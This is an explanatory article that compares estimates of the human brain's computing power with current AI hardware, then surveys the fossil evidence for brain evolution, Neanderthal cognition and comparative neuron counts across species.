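Physics may set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erased a single bit, an ideal computer with the same power supply could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The limit drops to about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and to about 10^19 with the multiplier circuits in today's chips.

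This argument has a gap, because the limit applies to a computer doing standard FLOP. In theory, a system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. If the brain did so, imitating it with ordinary arithmetic could require more FLOP than the limit. Several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the brain does not work this way, and his under-10% figure for 10^21 relies partly on their judgement.

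The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. It is the least developed of the four methods, and its results conflict. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of a single V100, an AI chip that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared how often signals cross a connection in the brain and in eight supercomputers, which suggested a figure of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

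| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, detecting edges and motion only | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, compared with one chip | up to 10^14 |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

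### What would raise or lower the figure

The main reason for a higher estimate is that single neurons may be complicated. A neuron receives most of its input on dendrites, branching fibres that can do some processing before the signal reaches the cell body. Zanichelli and colleagues list how much computation several neuron models need. The simplest common one, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its input, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. It takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, so the brain's 86 billion neurons would need up to about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, can take 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, or nearly 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

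To include the dendrites, modellers divide a neuron into compartments and run such equations for each one. Five compartments per neuron would bring the total to about 4 × 10^17, and a thousand to nearly 10^20. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate one detailed neuron model, and Carlsmith calculates that using such networks for every neuron could take 10^21 FLOP/s.

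An estimate of the brain's computing power can depend as much on how a simulation handles time as on the biology. Many simulations update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, even when no spike arrives. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that is 10^18 to 10^19 updates per second, although only 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it can reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, though the saving is smaller in dense networks that fire a lot. A high FLOP/s estimate may therefore reflect an inefficient simulation rather than what the brain does.

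Estimates could also be lower, for good reasons. Neurons are noisy, and many of them carry overlapping information, so a program might replace a whole group with something much simpler. Counting low-level events can also inflate an estimate. Calculating a computer chip's speed by modelling every transistor, for example, would give far too high a number, because a single multiplication involves many transistors. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones, but he notes that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary.

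### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates have mostly stayed in the upper half of the range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from 10^15 and raises it to about 3 × 10^16 on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This adjustment is questionable if it refers to energy efficiency, because a brain can spend very little energy on each signal and still use many more signals than a task requires.

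*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) adopts a central value of 10^16, with a range from 10^15 to 10^17. Sharma attributes this range to differences in what people count. Counting only spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, and including processing in dendrites and slower chemical signals raises the total. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, since neither comes from new measurements of the brain.

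Ma and Guo (2025) calculate a much higher figure of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*. They propose that neurons form spherical groups that store information as repeating patterns of activity. But they derived the spherical shape by calculating which arrangement would use the least energy, and they simulated groups of fewer than 1,000 neurons, sometimes only five or ten, so the whole-brain figure is a large extrapolation.

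### The dispute over 86 billion neurons

Even the number of neurons is in doubt. The figure of 86 billion goes back to a 2009 study of four men's brains, in which researchers turned brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted those carrying a protein found in neurons. The four counts averaged 86.1 billion with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out how little four brains can show about everyone else's. The margin of error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, multiplied by 3.182, the factor that statisticians use for a 95% interval with four data points:

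3.182 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 13 billion

The average for men could therefore be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons. A later study used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval from about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds that none of the differences in age, sex and brain weight between the two groups clearly explains the gap, and he concludes that nobody knows how many neurons the human brain has.

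Roberto Lent, whose group carried out the study of women, defends the figure of 86 billion in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stresses how hard it is to do this research on human brains after death, though he too recommends using such estimates cautiously. Counts for the cortex alone also vary. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study individuals differed by 100% or more.

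The dispute over the number of neurons hardly affects estimates of the brain's computing power. The range from 61 to 99 billion neurons spans a factor of 1.6, while the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten and the computation needed to model each spike by a factor of a hundred.

### Comparison with current hardware

A single AI chip now reaches Carlsmith's central estimate. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built from 200,000 chips, had a peak speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025, or 10^15 per chip (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Sharma gives about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for NVIDIA's Rubin chip, which entered volume production in 2026. The top-ranked general-purpose supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, reaches 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

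| Hardware | FLOP/s | Multiple of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| One Colossus chip (16-bit, peak) | 10^15 | 1 |
| One Rubin chip (4-bit, peak) | 5 × 10^16 | 50 |
| LineShine (64-bit, measured) | 2.2 × 10^18 | 2,200 |
| Colossus, March 2025 (16-bit, peak) | 2 × 10^20 | 200,000 |

These speeds aren't strictly comparable, because chips work faster on less precise numbers, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Rubin's figure also assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in its calculations. Even so, the hardware covers nearly all of the plausible range. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. If that pace continued after March 2025, the fastest one would reach 10^21 FLOP/s around the end of 2026.

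Peak speed is also hard to reach in practice. On a second benchmark, which depends more on moving data around, LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of its headline speed. Brain simulations also have trouble reaching peak speed, because spikes go to scattered places in memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that processing speed has grown roughly threefold every two years, but the bandwidth of connections between chips only 1.4-fold, so processors are often idle until data arrives.

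### Hardware without the right software

One simulation shows how little speed and size achieve by themselves. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each region and the strength of the connections between regions. The program ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s and produced firing patterns for a healthy brain at rest and for one with epilepsy. It was meant for studying brain disorders, and it can't hold a conversation or solve a puzzle.

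The simulation has roughly as many parts as a brain, but it lacks what a brain has learned. Feng and colleagues set the strengths of the synapses at random and kept them fixed, because too little is known about how synapses change across the whole brain. To save memory, their software can discard synapses and regenerate identical ones from a random seed when a spike arrives. This wouldn't work for a person's synapses, because years of experience have adjusted them.

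In AI, training takes the place of that experience, and it requires far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A computer that could run a human-level system might therefore not be powerful enough to train one. Forecasters who use the 10^15 figure also have to estimate training compute.

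### Does the brain mark an upper limit?

The brain had to develop under constraints that computers don't share. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the skull limits growth after that. The brain takes about a fifth of the energy that a resting adult uses, and for most of human history, a brain that used more would have required finding more food. The genome's three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify 10^14 synapses one by one, so genes can only provide rules for growing them.

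Neurons are also slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and many are much slower. According to Feng and colleagues, a message between neighbouring points in LineShine's network takes about a microsecond. A signal in a fast nerve fibre travels a tenth of a millimetre in that time. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, whereas LineShine's processors run at 1.55 billion cycles a second (TOP500, 2026).

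Evolution also cannot start over, since every intermediate version has to be a living animal that can reproduce. In the human eye, for instance, the nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in them, which creates a blind spot. An octopus's eye has no blind spot because its fibres lie behind the cells. An engineer could move the fibres, but natural selection would have to do so through small changes that each left the animal able to see.

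One reply is that evolution has had a long time to refine the brain and may have come close to the best design possible under these constraints. Ma and Guo calculate that the brain reaches 79% of the energy efficiency that Landauer's principle allows, but this depends on their unusually high estimate of its computing power. Sharma puts the brain about six orders of magnitude below the limit, though he notes that the comparison is loose because one FLOP involves many bit operations. He still finds the brain roughly 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as AI hardware in real use. That figure is also uncertain, because he calculates the brain's efficiency by dividing an assumed 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s by 20 watts.

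Even if the reply is right and no better thinking organ could weigh 1.4 kilograms, run on 20 watts and grow from a single cell, the brain doesn't set a limit for systems without those constraints. Engineers might never match it within them, but a computer can fill a building, and Colossus drew about 300 megawatts, 15 million times as much power as a brain.

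## The fossil and archaeological record of how human intelligence arose

The human brain evolved over about four billion years, but for most of that time no animal had a brain. Fossils, genes and stone tools give rough dates for each stage of its evolution. They also show that other human species once had brains as large as those of people today, so brain size alone can't explain why only *Homo sapiens* went on to farm, write and build computers.

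### From the first cells to the first computers

Researchers date the early stages mainly with fossils and molecular clocks. A fossil gives a minimum age, since a group must be at least as old as its oldest fossil. A molecular clock converts the genetic differences between living species into years, using fossils to set the rate, and usually gives older dates than the fossils alone.

*The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact* (2024) uses a molecular clock to date the last common ancestor of everything alive today to about 4.2 billion years ago. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) reports tenuous signs of life in rocks from 3.8 to 3.7 billion years ago and abundant signs only from 3.5 billion years ago. The older signs are uncertain because heat and pressure have altered the rocks, and because minerals or carbon from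 meteorites can look like the remains of microbes.

Complex cells, which keep their DNA in a nucleus and make up all animals and plants, came much later. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, estimate that these cells began to evolve around 3 billion years ago and that the last common ancestor of those alive today lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* (2026) estimates that this ancestor lived 1.78 billion years ago, or 2.05 billion if a disputed fossil is a red alga.

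Estimates of when animals first appeared depend partly on how researchers interpret rocks that contain no animal fossils. The oldest undisputed animal fossils are 574 million years old, but rocks more than 635 million years old contain fatty molecules that probably came from sponges. Researchers also use molecular clocks, which estimate dates from genetic differences. To set a maximum age for a clock, they choose a deposit that should have preserved any animals alive at the time but contains none. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) places the first animals in the early Ediacaran, a period that began 635 million years ago. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the deposits used to support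 such late dates, the Weng'an rocks in China. Similar rocks in Mongolia also contain no definite animals, although they formed 550 to 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The lack of animals in the Weng'an rocks is therefore weak evidence that animals had not yet evolved. Using older deposits to set the maximum age, the paper estimates that animals originated 800 to 700 million years ago.

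Nobody has found a fossil of the first nervous system, so biologists infer its age from living animals. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, notes that *Hydra* and sea anemones have a diffuse net of neurons, while worms, insects and vertebrates have a central cluster or brain. True neurons may therefore go back to the common ancestor of all these animals, and central nervous systems to the common ancestor of worms, insects and vertebrates. Lole Durbin and colleagues' preferred molecular clocks date this later ancestor to about 690 to 670 million years ago, but the oldest fossils of its descendants are only about 560 million years old. Brain tissue occasionally fossilizes. Strausfeld, Andrew and colleagues (2025), in *Brain anatomy of the Cambrian fossil Jianfengia multisegmentalis informs euarthropod phylogeny*, describe the brain of an arthropod that lived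 more than 500 million years ago.

Vertebrates had appeared by about 518 million years ago, though *A long-headed Cambrian soft-bodied vertebrate from the American Great Basin region* (2024) lists only a handful of kinds from that period. The mammal line separated from the reptile line 330 to 315 million years ago, according to *The decline and fall of the mammalian stem* (2024). Much of the growth of the mammalian cortex came later. In the skulls and brains sampled for *Digitized endocasts and brains* (2025), the neocortex, the six-layered part of the cortex, covers about 15% of the brain's surface in mammals from 60 million years ago and 58% in living ones. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) finds that primate brains have been growing relative to primate bodies for more than 55 million years. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*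 (2025) dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 6.3 and 5.5 million years ago. Species on the human side of that split are called hominins.

The table uses the clock date for the first life and round figures elsewhere. The last column gives the share of life's history that passed before the next stage began.

| Stage | Years ago | Share of life's history |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 4.2 billion | 58% |
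| Complex cells | 1.75 billion | 24% |
| Animals | 750 million | 2% |
| Central nervous systems | 680 million | 4% |
| Vertebrates | 518 million | 5% |
| Mammal line | 320 million | 6% |
| Primates | at least 55 million | 1% |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million | 0.08% |
| *Homo* | 2.8 million | 0.06% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0.007% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.0002% |
| Writing | 5,300 | 0.0001% |
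| Electronic computers | 80 | 0.000002% |

On these dates, 84% of life's history had passed before any animal had a central nervous system. The disputes over dates hardly change this figure. Counting from the first abundant traces of life to the first fossils of such animals also gives 84%, and mixing the earliest and latest dates gives 81% to 87%. Evolution took billions of years to produce human intelligence, but most of that time was spent getting from microbes to animals. Getting from the first brains to people took 560 to 680 million years.

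### Reading a brain from a skull

A brain rots soon after death, but the inside of the skull keeps its approximate size and shape. Researchers make an endocast, a physical or digital cast of that space, and measure its volume by sinking it in water or by computer. Most fossil skulls are broken, so someone has to reconstruct the missing parts first. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, give the example of a skull from Ngawi in Java, which measured 870 cubic centimetres in water and 959 from a scan. Their averages for the main hominins, with the chimpanzee at 405, are:

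| Species | Years ago | Mean volume (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | until 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Upper Palaeolithic | about 50,000 to 12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
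| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | about 300,000 | 512 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 100,000 | 426 | 1 |

Brain volume tripled in a little over three million years, but its growth did not closely match changes in behaviour. Hominins were making stone tools before 2.6 million years ago, arguably the biggest mental advance up to then, but Tattersall and colleagues find no accompanying increase in brain size. Brains have also shrunk by about 11% since the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, though researchers disagree about how recent that decrease is.

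An endocast also preserves some of the grooves on the brain's surface, but specialists disagree sharply about how to interpret them. It doesn't show how densely the neurons were packed or how they were connected. Even brain size relative to body size is often a guess, because few skulls are found with enough of the skeleton to estimate body weight.

### Did brains grow within species or in jumps?

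Tattersall and colleagues argue that most increases in brain size came with the arrival of new species, and that brains changed little in between. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached the opposite conclusion from 285 skulls. They split each skull's age into the average age of its species and the skull's difference from that average. If brains grew only when new species appeared, the species average should predict brain size and the difference should not. After allowing for body weight and for how the species are related, they found the reverse. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones, and the trend was steeper in more recent species. The number of times a lineage had split made no difference.

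The disagreement depends partly on how researchers divide the fossils into species. On Java, average brain volume rises from 917 cubic centimetres at Sangiran to 986 at Sambungmacan and 1,148 at Ngandong, the youngest of the three sites. If all the skulls belong to *Homo erectus*, this is growth within a single species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, most of the growth is a jump between species.

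Püschel and colleagues repeated their analysis with species merged, with disputed skulls reassigned at random and with 1,000 different family trees, and got the same result. The analysis is weakest on body weight, because they had no estimate for 184 of the 285 skulls and drew one at random from the range for the species. This could hide a link between heavier bodies and larger brains, but filling the gaps by another method gave the same answer.

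Other work also favours growth within lineages, though not at a steady pace. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes 64% to 88% of the increase in brain size to change within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises. It also cites Philip Gingerich's finding that brain size in *Homo* went through two periods of growth and two of standstill, with the first growth starting 2 million years ago. A burst of growth lasting a hundred thousand years would look like a jump if the nearest skulls dated from before and after it, so both camps may be describing the same events.

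*Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) casts doubt on whether there was a consistent trend. Hubbe and Harvati compared the shapes of 87 skulls with the predictions of six models of evolution. Random drift and long-term stability fitted best, and steady selection in one direction fitted poorly. But they had to pool the skulls into five or six groups per lineage, and with so few data points a weak trend is hard to distinguish from drift.

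### Modern skulls, late symbols

*Homo sapiens* appeared between about 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. Archaeologists use the term behavioural modernity for a set of habits that includes ornaments, art, multi-part tools and long-distance exchange. Tattersall and colleagues date the first clear signs of symbolic thought to around 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier. People with modern skulls therefore lived for at least 100,000 years without leaving much evidence of modern behaviour.

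Tattersall and colleagues attribute the delay to a late cognitive change. They propose that the brain of the first *Homo sapiens* was already capable of language, much as birds had feathers before they flew, and that someone invented language about 100,000 years ago. In their view, thinking in symbols then gave better results with less brain tissue, so large brains became a waste of energy and shrank. The timing of this last step is a problem, because the largest human brains in their table come from the Upper Palaeolithic, at least 50,000 years after the supposed change.

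Genetic studies raise an objection to the hypothesis that a late mutation made language possible. They suggest that the ancestors of some living African populations separated from other people well over 100,000 years ago, yet the descendants of both groups have the same capacity for language. The mutation would have had to occur before the split or spread to everyone afterwards.

Another explanation doesn't require any change in the brain. A difficult technique survives only if someone in each generation masters it. If, for example, each learner has a 1% chance of doing so, a group with 20 learners has an 82% chance of losing the technique in one generation, while a group with 500 has less than a 1% chance. Skills could therefore begin to accumulate once enough people were in contact, even if they were no cleverer than their ancestors.

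Some evidence fits the idea that human behaviour changed because populations grew or became better connected. In data compiled by Ben-Dor and Barkai, the greatest distance over which people moved stone for tools rose from a local scale in the earliest toolmaking to several hundred kilometres about 20,000 years ago. This could reflect wider exchange networks, but people travelling further would leave the same pattern. The best support is that farming, writing and computers all appeared without any known change in the brain, so a large change in behaviour doesn't require one. The explanation is still incomplete without a reason why populations grew or joined up when they did, and ancient population sizes are very uncertain.

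The delay may also be partly an illusion, because wood, hide, body paint and speech rarely survive. At Abric Romaní, a rock shelter in Spain, floods and mineral-rich water preserved nearly 600 wooden objects or their imprints, 13 of which Neanderthals had clearly shaped. *An Unprecedented Trove of Ancient Wooden Tools Uncovered at a Rock Shelter* (Hashemi, 2026) reports that these may have included hunting weapons, trays and plates. At most sites of that age, only the stone tools would have survived. As with the missing animals at Weng'an, the absence of such objects is weak evidence that they were never made, unless comparable sites show that they would have been preserved.

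The surviving stone tools show no single turning point either. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, the number of steps in making a tool stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. By the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Neanderthals, the length of cutting edge made from a given weight of stone was no longer rising much, but the pieces kept getting smaller. So the date of any "revolution" depends on the measure. This pattern fits a slow build-up of skills and an incomplete record better than a sudden change in the brain.

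### What Neanderthals and Denisovans could do

Neanderthals have the richest archaeological record of any extinct humans. They evolved in Europe and western Asia, probably from some form of *Homo heidelbergensis*. Throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters first appear in the time of *H. heidelbergensis*, so Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* may have inherited much of their technology from common ancestors.

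Researchers used to infer from the shape of Neanderthal skulls that Neanderthals had poor language, planning and memory. Cottier (2026), in *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*, describes a new analysis that estimated the volume of brain regions from digital endocasts. Several regions overlapped in size with those of modern humans. This undermines the older claims, but it is weaker evidence that Neanderthals were as intelligent as modern humans, since two regions of the same volume can work differently.

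Behaviour is better evidence. In a cave in Turkey, Neanderthals and the *Homo sapiens* who moved in later hunted in the same ways and had the same symbolic tradition of using seashells, some of them pierced. *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago* (Maule, 2026) reports that researchers suggest the two groups exchanged information, although they did not occupy the site at the same time. The groups might also have developed the same habits separately, since they lived among the same animals and shells. Either way, the Neanderthals there used shells in ways that archaeologists count as symbolic when *Homo sapiens* does the same.

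Much less is known about the Denisovans, an Asian group that geneticists identified in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone from a Siberian cave. Püschel and colleagues had to leave the Denisovans out of their 2024 analysis because they had no brain volume for the group. In 2025, Qiaomei Fu and colleagues matched proteins and DNA from a skull found at Harbin in China to the Denisovans. Tattersall and colleagues list that skull at 1,420 cubic centimetres and 146,000 years old, so at least one Denisovan had a brain as large as the average Neanderthal's. Denisovans also lived high on the Tibetan Plateau, where they had to cope with cold and thin air, but archaeologists can firmly attribute few objects to them.

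*Homo naledi* in South Africa and *Homo floresiensis* in Indonesia lived until quite recently with brains about the size of an *Australopithecus* brain, so hominins clearly did not all evolve towards larger brains. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that either species belongs in *Homo*. The cave where *Homo floresiensis* lived contains stone tools. Lee Berger's team argues that *Homo naledi* buried its dead, but many archaeologists reject this claim. If Berger is right, behaviour that people associate with large brains doesn't require a large brain.

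Fossils and artefacts can't settle how any of these species thought. Brain function, cognition and behaviour do not fossilise, as Libedinsky, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits*. A stone-tipped spear shows that its maker could carry out a plan with several steps, but not whether the maker learned by watching or by listening to an explanation. A pierced shell might have been an ornament, a sign of belonging to a group or a toy.

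### How the others disappeared

Neanderthals vanished about 40,000 years ago. Cottier notes that they had flourished across Eurasia for more than 300,000 years, through several ice ages, but lasted only a few thousand years after modern humans arrived. Modern humans therefore probably contributed to their disappearance. Tattersall and colleagues say the ability to plan let *Homo sapiens* eliminate its rivals.

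But a small disadvantage of any kind would have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct. A population that shrinks by 2% each generation falls to less than 2% of its original size in 5,000 years. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, so slightly fewer surviving children, a new disease or a run of bad winters could have caused such a decline. Their extinction is therefore poor evidence that they were less intelligent.

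Neanderthals and Denisovans left descendants. *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size* (Hashemi, 2026) reports that about 20% of people with European ancestry carry at least one copy of a Neanderthal variant, which researchers have linked to a smaller visual region of the brain and a slightly lower risk of schizophrenia. Some people in Asia and Oceania carry Denisovan DNA. Both groups may have disappeared partly because they were absorbed into a larger population, although nobody knows when or how the last Denisovans died.

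*Homo sapiens* can't have caused the extinction of every other human species. The last known *Homo erectus* fossils, from Ngandong on Java, are about 110,000 years old, and modern humans probably reached the island tens of thousands of years later.

### The only species, or the only survivor?

*Homo sapiens* is the only surviving human species, but a trait can look unique because every other lineage that had it has died out. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem for traits that seem to have evolved only once in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The risk of this mistake is clear for human intelligence, since the other lineages most likely to have shared it disappeared within the last 1% of the time since humans split from chimpanzees.

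Whether any other species reached human-level intelligence depends on how that level is defined. *Homo sapiens* is the only species known to have developed farming, writing or science, but it had developed none of them when the Neanderthals died out, more than 150,000 years after our species appeared. It is fairer to compare Neanderthals with the *Homo sapiens* of their own time. The two look similar in hunting, woodworking and probably the use of symbols, although *Homo sapiens* left far more art and spread much further. It is reasonable to think that Neanderthals had general intelligence close to the human level, but the record can't show whether they would ever have built cities.

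Even if they did reach that level, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* would not be two fully independent cases. Their brains grew separately to more than 1,400 cubic centimetres, but both lines probably started from an ancestor whose brain was already about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

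## How the human brain differs from other animal brains

Fossil skulls show little more than brain size, but in living species researchers can also count the brain's cells, trace its connections and watch it develop. Comparing species in these ways has ruled out several simple explanations of human intelligence. The best remaining measure is the number of neurons in the cortex. Humans clearly have more of these than elephants and apes, but researchers still disagree about whales.

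### Brain size and body size

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, compared with about 4.6 kg for an African elephant's and 7 kg for a fin whale's, so absolute size does not determine intelligence across all animals. It is a fairly good predictor within one group. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) cites an analysis in which absolute brain size predicted the abilities of non-human primates better than size relative to the body. It is a poor predictor between groups. A cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's, and *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) rates crows and parrots as the equals of chimpanzees, although the birds' brains weigh only 1 to 25 grams.

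Humans don't have the largest brains relative to body weight either. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight, which *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) notes is far below the highest share among mammals.

The measure that does single out humans is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for a mammal of its size. In the version that Harry Jerison introduced in 1973, with both masses in grams:

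EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A 65 kg person has an expected brain mass of about 194 grams, so a 1.5 kg brain gives an EQ of nearly 8. Gorillas are at least as heavy as people but have brains about a third as large, so their EQ is much lower. African elephants have an EQ of about 1.3. A minke whale with a 2.7 kg brain and a 6.8-tonne body has an EQ of only 0.6, though some dolphins score above 4. Crows also have large brains for their size.

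EQ also has problems. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, yet gorillas do better on cognitive tests. An animal's EQ also depends on which species are used to calculate its expected brain size. *Aging*, an article on elephants, gives them an EQ of about 2.0 instead of 1.3. When Herculano-Houzel compared people with a sample of primates that left out the great apes, the human brain was within 10% of its expected size. She suggests that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies, and that the human brain is not unusually large for our body size.

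Jerison's formula also assumes that doubling an animal's body mass multiplies its expected brain mass by the same factor, whether the animal is a mouse or an elephant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this gives a straight line. Venditti and colleagues tested that assumption on 1,504 mammal species in 2024 and found a curve instead:

log(brain) = a + b × log(body) + c × (log(body))²

The value of c is about −0.019. Because it is negative, the curve flattens as bodies get heavier, and brain mass rises about 44% less steeply in the largest mammals than in the smallest. A straight line therefore predicts too large a brain for a very large animal, which partly explains why elephants and whales have a low EQ. A single curve fitted the data better than a separate straight line for each order of mammals. Nobody knows why the relationship curves. Allowing for metabolic rate or the efficiency of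 brain connections didn't remove the curvature.

Humans still stand out after this correction. Venditti and colleagues estimated how fast brain size changed, relative to the curve, along each branch of the mammal family tree. On the branch leading to humans, it changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. Primates as a whole were already unusual. Brain mass increased on more than 80% of their branches, while body mass increased on fewer than 65%.

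### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Because a brain's weight doesn't show how many neurons it contains, Herculano-Houzel and Lent developed the isotropic fractionator, a technique for counting cell nuclei. It produced the disputed figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. Researchers grind each region of a preserved brain in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact, one per cell. They dye the nuclei, shake the liquid until it is evenly mixed and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples. An antibody that sticks only to the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the cells are neurons.

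If a sample of 100 nanolitres contains 100 nuclei and the whole suspension measures 200 millilitres, the tissue had 200 million cells. If the antibody marks 10% of the nuclei, 20 million of those cells were neurons.

The table compares some of the results, with neurons in billions. For the raven, the last column covers the pallium, the wider forebrain region that includes the cortex in mammals. The raven figures come from a 2016 study by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues.

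| Species | Brain mass | Neurons, whole brain | Neurons, cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 | 3.2 (disputed) |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 | 16 |
| Gorilla | 570 g | about 30 (estimate) | 8 to 9 (estimate) |
| Chimpanzee | 450 g | | 6 to 7 |
| Baboon | 150 g | | 2.9 |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to cognition. The elephant has 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in most mammals. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the extra neurons handle signals from the trunk or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

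That explanation matters because Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that cognitive ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. By that measure, elephants would rank far above people. After the elephant count, she and her colleagues concluded that the number in the cortex was what mattered. That conclusion is reasonable if the extra neurons do serve the trunk, but the researchers had not traced the connections that would show this.

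### A scaled-up primate brain

Brains of the same weight can contain very different numbers of neurons because groups of mammals add neurons in different ways. Herculano-Houzel describes the pattern with a power law, in which M is brain mass and N is the number of neurons:

- Rodents: M is proportional to N^1.55, so ten times as many neurons need a brain 35 times as heavy.
- Primates other than humans: M is proportional to N^1.056, so ten times as many neurons need a brain only 11 times as heavy.

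In rodents, neurons get bigger as the brain gains more of them, while in primates their average size hardly changes. A capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75-gram brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey has a 52-gram brain with 3.7 billion. A rodent would need a 35 kg brain to have as many neurons as a person.

Herculano-Houzel then used the two rules to predict what a 1.5 kg brain should contain, again in billions of neurons:

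| Region | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

Suzana Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Humans have so many neurons because primate brains pack neurons densely and the human brain is the largest of them. The cortex accounts for 82% of the human brain's mass but only 19% of its neurons, a share of neurons similar to that in many other mammals.

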